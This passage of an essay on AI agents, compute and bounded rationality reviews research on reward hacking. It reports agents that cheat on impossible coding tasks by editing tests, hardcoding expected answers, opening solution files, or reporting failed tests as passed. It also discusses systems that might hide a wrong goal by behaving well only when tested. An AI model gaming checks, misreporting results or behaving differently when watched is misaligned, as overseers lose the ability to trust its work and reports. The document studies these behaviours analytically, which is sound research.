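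Higher spending on agents doesn't always mean harder tasks, either. Researchers also ran more agents at once, and by mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up. A thousand agents could do the same. Technical help and monitoring training runs were two of the uses that grew most at OpenAI, and agents succeed at monitoring 79% of the time.

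Freed computing capacity tends to be used for something else. In August, OpenAI restricted experiments with Astra-class models for security reasons, and within a week the share of its processors used for those experiments fell by 59%. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

Long tasks could also get expensive because agents have to repeat them. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Ord's original model with the cost of retrying. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours and costs $1 for each hour of human work it attempts, while a person costs $100 an hour and always succeeds. A task of length t hours takes the agent 2^(t/10) attempts on average, so the agent is cheaper until that number reaches 100, at about 66 hours. Making computing ten times cheaper would raise this limit only to 100 hours, while doubling the half-life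 would raise it to 133.

Cheaper computing raises the limit more in the revised model. With k at 0.6, the agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about 235 hours, and a tenfold fall in the price of computing raises that limit to about 460 hours. Both versions assume that recognising a success costs nothing and that every attempt has the same chance of succeeding. Retrying would not have helped on the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 never solved.

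OpenAI's bills combine all of a researcher's tasks, so it is hard to tell from them whether long tasks are getting more expensive. Agents have become more efficient on a fixed set of tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 and scored lower. The cost of the longest task people attempt could still rise, because they keep attempting longer ones.

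### Easy work and wasted effort

OpenAI's researchers are unusual users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations with ChatGPT. Some of those requests were surely difficult, but making an email more polite doesn't get harder when a better model comes out. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra showed the model looking for low-carb snacks, an easier task than the test of research-level mathematics on which it scored close to the maximum.

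An agent can use a lot of computation even on an easy task. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) describes a request to replace one email icon on a web page with another already in the project. A capable agent may spend several minutes on this two-line change, rereading the icon library and studying the structure of a site it has edited many times.

The paper tests a remedy in which the agent estimates how much a task needs, tries the smallest plan that might work, and looks further only if a check fails. On 121 simulated edits, this approach succeeded every time and cost 85% less than the best of the more cautious approaches, which also succeeded every time. The simulation shows how much a cautious policy would waste, but doesn't measure how often real agents follow one. A live agent based on GPT-4o also read more than it needed to, though the excess was smaller.

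The icon would have been just as correct with a seventh of the effort, so heavy use of computing is poor evidence that computing limits what an agent can do.

### Which uses are at the limit?

How close an agent is to its limit depends on how often it may fail. Suppose a shop's agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours. The owner can let it work overnight on new stock-control software, because a failed attempt does little harm if someone tests the program in the morning. If the agent pays suppliers with nobody checking, the owner may want 99% reliability, and a payment that takes a person 20 minutes to prepare could already be too long. The same agent can therefore have no spare capacity when making payments, even though it has some when writing software, which is much harder.

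Agents are currently at their limit in reinforcement learning, on new benchmarks and in the long coding projects that AI companies delegate, because the people in charge benefit from raising the difficulty. They also reach it on short tasks that need near-perfect reliability, and on work that calls for judgment, where more computing may not help much. Polishing emails, looking up facts and making small edits leave agents with spare capacity, and for many of these tasks it grows with every new model. The reply's fourth premise, that difficulty grows at least as fast as capacity, is false for that kind of work, and OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt it even for its researchers' longer tasks.

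## Does spare capacity or a binding limit drive the exploitation of flawed measures?

People usually judge an agent's work by a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for what they actually want. *Proxy exploitation*, often called reward hacking or Goodhart's law, means raising the score in ways that do not serve the actual goal or that harm it. Having computing to spare could lead an agent to do this, and so could working at the limit of its ability.

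*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which agents controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The aim was short commutes, but the agents' reward was the average speed of the traffic. Agents with small neural networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because passengers were stuck on the ramp.

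According to the *slack hypothesis*, a bounded agent does the intended task because it lacks the capacity to find loopholes, so cheaper computing leads to more exploitation. According to the *pressure hypothesis*, agents exploit a proxy when the intended task is beyond them and a loophole is an easier way to score well. Cheaper computing should then reduce exploitation, unless people respond by setting harder tasks.

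### What the score leaves out

Some theoretical work supports the slack hypothesis. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose proxy objective omits some of what people care about. Resources in the model are limited, so improving one thing eventually means giving up another.

In their example, the designers of a system that recommends articles and videos care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the scores for these four goals, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The agent's proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

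Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises until all four scores are 5, which makes 20. If the agent keeps going until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each and the total falls to about 14. The proxy, revenue plus engagement, rises the whole way, from 2 to about 14. An agent too weak to go past the point where all four scores are 5 would therefore have served the designers better.

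Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, everything the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. They also give the condition under which the damage has no limit. For any minimum level of total value, each thing people care about must stay within finite bounds across all the feasible states that reach that level. Fully optimizing the proxy will then push total value below any given level, provided something the proxy omits can fall far enough.

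These theorems describe the end point of optimization, not how much computation an agent needs to reach it. They also assume that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can still gain if they keep updating the proxy.

### Scores that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline in language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its score as the proxy. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it, so that they could compare the smaller models' proxy scores with the large model's "true" score.

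They raised the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. In both cases, they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's by the *KL divergence*, which is zero if every answer is as likely as before and grows as the probabilities change. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true score followed these formulas:

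best-of-n: true score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b·log d)

The number a reflects how quickly the true score improves at first, and b reflects how quickly exploitation reduces that gain. In best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at a distance of d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to make them worse.

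The true score can decline slowly after its peak. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If a is 1 and b is ¼, the true score peaks at 1 with about 150 answers and is still 0.95 with 1,000. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

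One finding counts against a simple version of the slack hypothesis. A language model with five times as many parameters reached its best true score at almost the same divergence as the smaller model, with almost the same gap between its proxy and true scores. More optimization caused the true score to decline, but using a larger model did not make the decline worse.

In experiments by Pan and colleagues, greater capability often led agents to exploit flawed measures. They tested nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, diabetes treatment and a video game. With five of the proxies, more capable agents achieved less of what the designers wanted. In four of the five, the drop was sudden. On the simulated highway, for example, agents above a certain size stopped merging. But in the video game, when the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks did better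 on both the proxy and the true score.

### The same curves in current models

The models in those experiments are now obsolete, but the pattern still appears. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as the number of sampled answers grows. This is direct evidence for the slack hypothesis, because the problems stayed the same and only the amount of computing changed.

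Developers now often train models on open-ended tasks with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a second model uses to judge answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model this way to answer medical questions, with a cheap model as the judge. Every 20 steps, both the cheap judge and a stronger one scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

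Again, larger models were not worse. Late in training, the gap between the two judges on the medical questions averaged 50 points for the smallest model and 40 for the largest, and the pattern was the same on the science questions. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by scoring answers on a new random subset of the criteria at each step. Dropping about half the criteria raised the largest model's late-training science score from 50% to 57%.

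A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from a rubric, the kind of omission that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models could satisfy the listed criteria while their answers got worse on qualities the rubric didn't mention, such as relevance and conciseness. Even in the most favourable case with a strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version when the judges ignored the rubric and assessed overall quality.

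The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines in training methods that use no separate reward model. Developers can slow the decline by retraining reward models on new human feedback, but each round helps less than the last.

There is also a limit that computing cannot lift. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the largest achievable true gain grows roughly as

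√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons between answers used to train the proxy, and K is the permitted KL divergence. More optimization helps only while K is below about log M. Beyond that, better results require more data about what people prefer. In their experiments, M rose from 600 to 300,000. If the gain is simply proportional to the square root of log M, this 500-fold increase in data raises it by only about 40%. An agent with plenty of computing can therefore still be short of information about its real task, much like Simon's house seller.

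### Tasks with no honest solution

The pressure hypothesis is easiest to test on tasks that nobody can complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by altering the tests in two sets of programming problems to contradict the instructions. In one problem, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test accepts only 3. A program that follows the instructions fails, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers told the agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flaw.

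The agents often cheated anyway. The table shows how often they did so when repairing real software projects whose tests contained an outright contradiction.

| Model | Cheating rate | Cheating rate if the agent can hand the task to a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Only slightly lower |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |

When the tests instead contained a single wrong value, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repairs, but on only 2.9% of short contest problems with the same kind of error. Some agents edited the tests. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

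Newer models still do this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on the impossible tasks, and each model cheated on 78% to 100% of them. The same models cheated on at most 2% of the programming problems in EvilGenie, nearly all of which can be solved honestly.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) had already reported this contrast within its own problem set. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the expected answers directly into its program once across 145 well-posed problems and four times across nine problems with faulty or ambiguous tests. Some of those nine were practically impossible to pass honestly, because the tests accepted only one arbitrary choice among several correct answers.

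Agents therefore cheat far more when honest work cannot succeed, as the pressure hypothesis predicts. But Zhong and colleagues also found that more capable models generally cheated more, which fits the slack hypothesis because finding an exploit also takes ability. Tests on impossible tasks also can't show how cheating changes as a task gradually gets harder.

### Harder tasks for the same agent

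*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models standard and hard versions of the same multi-step tasks. The hard versions had more data, stricter requirements and tighter limits on time and memory, but offered the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls (steps such as running a command) on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones.

All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions than on the standard ones. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last increase is too small to be conclusive by itself, but an increase in all 13 models is hard to explain by chance.

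*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied the difficulty of both the honest solution and the exploit. One of its games was the Tower of Hanoi, in which players move a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The game takes at least 7 moves with three disks and at least 127 with seven. The agents could also cheat by exploiting a bug or looking for a file containing the solution. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. In a separate test with the word game Wordle, they cheated less when the solution file was harder to find.

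Some of this pressure came from the rules of the task rather than a shortage of computing. The researchers made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses allowed from six to two. Even a perfect player usually can't identify the word in two guesses, so a faster computer would not have helped much.

Harder tasks can also make agents more likely to learn to cheat. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), all the unmonitored training runs on hard problems led to cheating, compared with 60% of those on easier problems, where it also began later. Making the loophole harder to use has a weaker effect. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), this delayed cheating during training but did not prevent it. Developers prefer to train agents on tasks the agents often fail, so training may regularly create conditions in which cheating is advantageous.

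### Do agents cheat because they are failing?

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of pressure inside language models. They compared a model's internal activity on stories about everyday tasks going well and going badly, and extracted the pattern that distinguished the two kinds of story. None of the stories involved cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, this pattern grew stronger over the ten turns before the agent cheated on an impossible task, and faded soon afterwards.

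On one task, moderately weakening the pattern cut the agent's cheating rate from 97% to 39%. The agent still recognized that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept submitting honest attempts for longer. Weakening the pattern further stopped the cheating, but the agent then often reported that failed tests had passed.

The evidence from two other models is weaker. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs that ended in cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, it grew stronger before cheating on impossible tasks but not in a simulated business assignment, where most of the agents that cheated did so after no more than one rejection.

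Agents sometimes cheat on a task before they have had time to fail at it. In their main experiment, Roth and colleagues took ordinary computing tasks and added a folder that contained the official solution and tests. With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 35% of tasks. Agents opened them more often on harder tasks, even when told to avoid unintended solutions. But in half of the runs that involved cheating, the agent had cheated within the first quarter of the run. The models could find honest solutions to most of the tasks, so cheating was often just quicker.

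### Honest work, exploits and budgets

A simple model can combine the two hypotheses. Let h be the computation an agent needs for the honest solution, e the computation it needs to find and use an exploit, and C its budget. Suppose the agent optimizes only its score. The table shows the four cases for a budget of 100.

| h | e | Pass-or-fail proxy | Proxy that keeps paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | Fails | Earns what it can from partial honest work |
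| 200 | 20 | Exploits | Exploits if that pays more than partial honest work |
| 60 | 150 | Solves the task honestly | Solves the task honestly |
| 60 | 20 | Can do either | Solves the task, then exploits with what is left |

Suppose a pass-or-fail task takes 200 units of computation to solve honestly (h) and 20 to exploit (e). An agent fails if its budget (C) is below 20, can pass only by cheating if it is between 20 and 200, and can pass honestly if it is above 200. Under a pass-or-fail proxy, exploitation therefore occurs mainly when C is between e and h. The slack hypothesis is right about the lower end of this range, where more computation makes the exploit possible, and the pressure hypothesis is right about the upper end, where more computation makes cheating unnecessary. The range doesn't exist if the exploit takes more computation than the honest solution.

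The range where cheating is the only way to pass matters for Simon's reply to the convergence argument, because agents stay in it if difficulty keeps pace with capacity. Suppose computing gets ten times cheaper and people set tasks that are ten times harder, but the loophole stays the same. The budget rises from 100 to 1,000 and h from 200 to 2,000, while e remains 20. The agent still can't do the task honestly, and the exploit now takes 2% of its budget instead of 20%.

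Developers can respond by making exploits harder. Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks on the agents' work, which cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the success rate almost unchanged. Differences in e could also explain why agents in *ImpossibleBench* cheated more on impossible tasks whose original versions were easier. None of the altered tasks had an honest solution, so h was out of reach for all of them, but an agent probably has to understand less of the software to cheat on a simple task, which lowers e.

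If both routes are within an agent's limits, a pass-or-fail score doesn't determine which one the agent takes. An agent that saves effort will cheat when e is below h, which would explain the early cheating on the computing tasks. Training can also make an agent more or less likely to cheat. Thaman compared two models that were trained differently from the same original model, and found cheating rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

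Spare capacity is also dangerous when a system is rewarded for every further gain on a flawed measure. Suppose a shop's manager has 100 units of computing and must raise the average customer rating. Improving the service takes 60 units and raises the rating to 4.5 stars. Another 20 units would let the manager identify unhappy customers who would delete their reviews in return for a refund, which would raise the rating to 4.8. A manager that only has to reach 4.5 stars can stop after improving the service, but one that must get the highest possible rating has a reason to use its spare computing to find those customers.

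Real proxies have many flaws, and some take more computing to exploit than others. The sudden drops on the highway look like the result of the system becoming able to exploit one large flaw. The smooth curves for reward models look more like the result of optimization exploiting many small flaws, a few at a time.

### Changing only the budget

Most experiments with agents changed the task or compared different models. A more capable model usually finds both honest solutions and exploits more easily, so h and e fall together, and its training may also have changed its tendency to cheat. A cleaner test would keep the model, task and loophole the same and change only the budget.

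In one of Thaman's tasks, for example, the agent had to extract certain identifiers from a large log, which took roughly eight tool calls. In one run, o3 found a file that already contained them and copied them, using only two calls. If those figures are typical, the agent should fail with a budget of one call, cheat with two to seven, and cheat less often with eight or more. If the reward instead kept rising as the agent found more ways to increase its score, cheating should remain common above eight calls.

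Researchers could also make the honest work and the budget ten times larger without changing the exploit. The simple model predicts that cheating would not become rarer. If agents with 80 calls cheated on the original task as often as agents with five, that would count against the pressure hypothesis, because it would suggest that agents cheat to save effort or out of habit.

Researchers running such a test would have to tell each agent its budget, or the agent would have no reason to behave differently until its calls ran out. Each run should also start without memory of earlier ones, because when Roth and colleagues let agents remember previous games of Wordle, those that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

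## When agents fail at the limit of their ability, do they fail as maximizers?

If tasks get harder as fast as agents improve, agents will keep failing at some of them. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way every time. For example, an AI shop manager whose only goal was to sell as many items as possible would set prices too low on every run. A manager that was not capable enough for the job might set them too low on one run and too high on the next.

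Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears of AI pursuing a wrong goal assume that very intelligent systems will also be very consistent. People are intelligent, but often a "hot mess" of conflicting behaviour. In a small survey, four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single goal explained their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the rankings reflect only 11 people's impressions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same pattern in the errors of AI models.

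### Bias and variance

Suppose a shop needs 100 loaves of bread, and its owner asks the same agent for an order many times. The *bias* is the distance between the average order and 100. The *variance* is the average squared distance between each order and the average order. The average squared error is then

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance's share of the total error.

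| Orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

Error-incoherence describes the make-up of an agent's errors, not their size. An agent that orders 99 or 101 loaves also scores 100%, even though it is never off by more than one loaf.

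The same idea applies to multiple-choice questions. Suppose an agent answers a four-option question correctly 40% of the time. Measured with squared errors, its error-incoherence is 40% if it always picks the same wrong answer when it fails, and 60% if its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version that replaces squared errors with the KL divergence, but the other versions gave similar results.

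### The experiments

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and safety questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. They also fixed bugs in real software in SWE-bench. The researchers collected at least 30 answers or attempts for each question or task. On GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the example questions that the model saw first.

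In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an optimizer that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical valley. Each network learned to predict the next step from the current position, then took 2,048 steps using its own predictions. Because the researchers knew exactly where the lowest point was, they could measure whether the networks missed it in the same direction or in different ones.

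### Longer tasks and larger models

On every kind of task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence rose by almost the same amount in small and large models, although the large ones made fewer errors.

Questions that need more reasoning are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The answers with more reasoning had much higher error-incoherence, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. This still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes scattered answers. On some questions, a short argument may support only one answer, while longer arguments can support several.

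The effect of model size was less clear. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but in Llama 3, errors on the hardest questions did not become less coherent with size. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

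In the optimizer experiment, larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

### What more attempts can fix

Cheaper computing lets an agent afford to try a task several times and combine the results, which is called *ensembling*. Averaging n independent attempts divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged. If an agent orders 100 or 120 loaves equally often, averaging four orders cuts the variance from 100 to 25. The squared bias stays at 100, so the total error falls from 200 to 125, and error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, falls from 50% to 20%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on GPQA, combining up to 32 answers. Letting models reason for longer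 also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

Extra computing spent in this way makes an agent's errors smaller but more consistent. It can even make the agent wrong more often if the agent takes a vote instead of an average. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, give the condition for a vote among many attempts to succeed:

p − κ(1 − p) > 0

Here p is the chance that one attempt is right, and κ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong answer. Suppose p is 40%. If the wrong answers are split evenly among three options, κ is a third and the margin is +0.2, so more votes make the right answer more likely to win. If all the wrong answers are the same, κ is 1 and the margin is −0.2, so more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

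Ensembling is also harder for agents that act in the world. An agent can answer a question 32 times, but once it has signed a lease and seen how the shop does, it can't go back and try 31 others.

### From scattered errors to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, so the plant melts down. They argue that language models are not naturally optimizers and that developers have to train them to act like optimizers. Small deviations also tend to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

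Failures of this kind occurred in Vending-Bench, an earlier experiment in which language models had to run a simple simulated business for a long time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failures and never recovered, and that results varied greatly from run to run.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception for flawed training goals. They divide bias into the system's average departure from its training goal and that goal's departure from what people wanted. Greater capability may reduce variance and the first kind of bias, but it can't correct a flawed goal. The traffic agents that stopped cars on the ramp to raise the average speed failed consistently because their training goal was flawed. The researchers therefore think their results make work on reward hacking relatively more important.

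### Do scattered answers mean scattered goals?

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. In a reply, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

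An agent can behave in varied ways while pursuing one goal. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best strategy is to choose at random. Similarly, a manager that wanted to hide its losses might falsify a different entry in the accounts each week.

The coding results are especially hard to interpret in terms of goals, because they record only which tests a program passed. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so variance makes up a fraction p of the error. A test that the agent never passes counts as pure bias, even if it writes a completely different faulty program each time. A high error-incoherence on SWE-bench therefore means that much of the error came from tests the agent could often pass, but it doesn't show what the agent was trying to do when it failed.

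Consistent errors don't prove that an agent has a wrong goal, either, because a false belief can also produce the same mistake every time. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about mortgage applications, using two versions of the documents for each question and answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after an error on the first as after a correct answer. Differences in difficulty between questions explain only part of this. If Gemini had had a 50% chance of answering each version correctly on 46% of the questions, and had always been right on the rest, it would have made about as many errors, but the ratio would have been only about 3.4. The paper attributes most of the errors to false beliefs, such as the assumption that all wire transfers are international.

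The critical post also says the study practically assumes away AI systems that hide a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, replied that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want. That is true only if the system pursues its goal during the tests, since a system that answered correctly whenever it was tested would add nothing to bias or variance.

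The two sides also disagree about how model size affects coherence. According to the post, larger models' errors were at least as coherent as smaller models' in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein countered that two of the three main comparisons linked greater intelligence to greater incoherence. But those two were the survey of impressions and the experiment with tiny imitation optimizers, and the third, which compared actual language models, gave mixed results. In their revised summary, the researchers call the relationship inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein considers the effect of task length "extremely robust", and the post accepts that the study could have honestly reported that result.

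### A few consistent failures

Even very high error-incoherence may not be reassuring. Suppose a shop's agent fails at 100 tasks out of 1,000. In 99 of them it makes a random mistake that costs £10, and in one it sends £100,000 to an account it controls. The one deliberate failure causes 99% of the loss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

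The experiments could easily have missed rare behaviour. If an agent gives a certain answer 1% of the time, there is a 74% chance that it won't appear in 30 samples. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples were enough for stable averages over a whole test, but they note that more samples can reveal rare answers to individual questions.

The critical post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of a millionth, and questions whether its high error-incoherence is reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position to be in, because the model's bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent over time or between copies. Scattered errors partly cancel out. If 1,000 copies of an agent each misstate a payment by £10 in a random direction, the total is typically out by about £300. If they all err in the same direction, it is out by £10,000.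 But this doesn't help with errors that can't offset one another, such as random accidents at a power plant.

### Evidence from newer models

The experiments date from the summer of 2025, and models with much longer task time horizons have since replaced those tested. Evidence from later work is indirect and mixed.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Part of their reliability score measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If the agent completes a task with probability p, this measure is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

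Agents can also become more consistent on very long tasks because they nearly always fail. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5 models controlled a simulated body. As the tasks got longer, their success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and finally 7%. The success rate varied most between runs at the middle lengths and much less at the longest, but there were only three runs at each length. These figures don't show whether the agents failed in the same way each time.

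On short questions, models often repeat the same error. Shen and Yao took 20 answers to each question and looked at the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers usually clustered on one option, more strongly in larger models and in those trained to reason. This seems to conflict with the trend that Hägele and colleagues found on the hardest questions. However, choosing only questions where the most common answer was wrong favours those with a popular wrong answer.

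More reasoning doesn't always remove such errors. When Qwen3-8B answered a story-based puzzle incorrectly without reasoning, it gave the same wrong answer after full reasoning 62% of the time. On a broad knowledge test, it did so 26% of the time. Errors caused by misleading information can also be consistent. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam, and adding a red herring to the questions made them less accurate, but their answers stayed consistent across repeated attempts.

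Most of this evidence fits the finding about task length, since the repeated errors come from short questions. A direct test would run a current model many times on each of several tasks of different lengths and record what the agent did in each failed attempt.

### What this adds to Simon's reply

Simon's reply to the convergence argument is that agents will keep satisficing. The experiments suggest that a bounded agent may also fall short of the maximum by aiming for the best result and missing in a different direction each time. An agent trained to maximize a score therefore won't necessarily behave like a maximizer on long tasks at the limit of its ability.

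But the study doesn't show that agents will stay at that limit. If people keep giving better models the same work, hard tasks will become easy, and on easy questions larger models made fewer errors, which were also more consistent. Ensembling has a similar effect. With cheap computing, agents could therefore make rare, consistent errors on familiar work and scattered errors on the longest new tasks.

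The method also needs a correct result to measure bias against. When Hägele and colleagues asked open-ended safety questions, the meaning of the replies generally varied more with longer reasoning, but they could not measure bias because there was no single right reply. The same problem arises for a manager told to make as much profit as possible, because nobody knows which decisions would be best.

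## What does an open-ended goal do to an agent that can never finish?

A manager told to make as much profit as possible has an *open-ended* goal, meaning that no state counts as finished. Cheaper computing can change what an agent with such a goal does, even if the agent still can't come close to making the best decisions.

### Four kinds of goal

Goals differ in what would make an agent stop working on them.

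| Kind of goal | Example for a shop's manager | When the effort stops |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable | Get this year's tax return accepted | When the tax office accepts it |
| Maintaining a state | Keep the freezer at −18°C | Never for good, but little is needed while the temperature is right |
| Time-limited | Make as much profit as possible by 31 December | At the deadline |
| Open-ended | Make as much profit as possible | When more effort costs more than it brings in |

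A small change of wording can turn one kind of goal into another. A manager told to keep the freezer at −18°C has almost nothing to do while the thermostat works. If it is told to make it as likely as possible that the freezer stays at −18°C, it also has reason to add a spare generator, and then another in case the spare fails. A deadline limits how long the manager works but not how much it does in that time, since it could rent a thousand computers for December.

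### Where the effort stops

Suppose t units of effort bring a gain of ln(1 + t), where ln is the natural logarithm, and each unit costs c. The gain never stops growing, but it grows more and more slowly. The first 9 units bring a gain of 2.3, and the next 90 bring another 2.3. An agent that wants the largest gain after costs maximizes

ln(1 + t) − c × t

After t units of effort, further effort adds gain at a rate of 1/(1 + t), so the agent should stop when this rate falls to c, at t = 1/c − 1.

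Now suppose the goal can be fully met, and any gain beyond 3 has no value. The agent reaches a gain of 3 after about 19 units (e³ − 1) and then has no reason to continue.

| Cost per unit of effort | Effort on the open-ended goal | Effort on the satiable goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 19 |

When computation is expensive, both agents stop at the same point, so an observer couldn't tell their goals apart. When it becomes cheap, one does over 50 times as much work as the other.

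The agent with the open-ended goal spends 0.9 in the first row of the table and just under 1 in the last, while its effort grows 111-fold, so the owner may not notice the extra effort from the bills. If a unit of effort is an email to a supplier or an experiment with prices, the people it affects will certainly notice.

This calculation doesn't require the agent to get close to a maximum, and it never does, because the gain has no maximum. Simon's reply to the convergence argument can therefore be right that agents stay bounded, while cheap computing can still change their conduct a great deal.

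How much the agent's effort changes depends on how quickly the gains from more effort shrink. If the gain were 1 − 1/(1 + t), which never exceeds 1, the agent would stop at 1/√c − 1, so the cost of effort, c, would have to fall a hundredfold for the agent to do roughly ten times as much. That cost also includes more than computing. A manager that needs a person to approve every order can't place a thousand orders a day, however cheap its calculations are.

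### Why computing is worth acquiring

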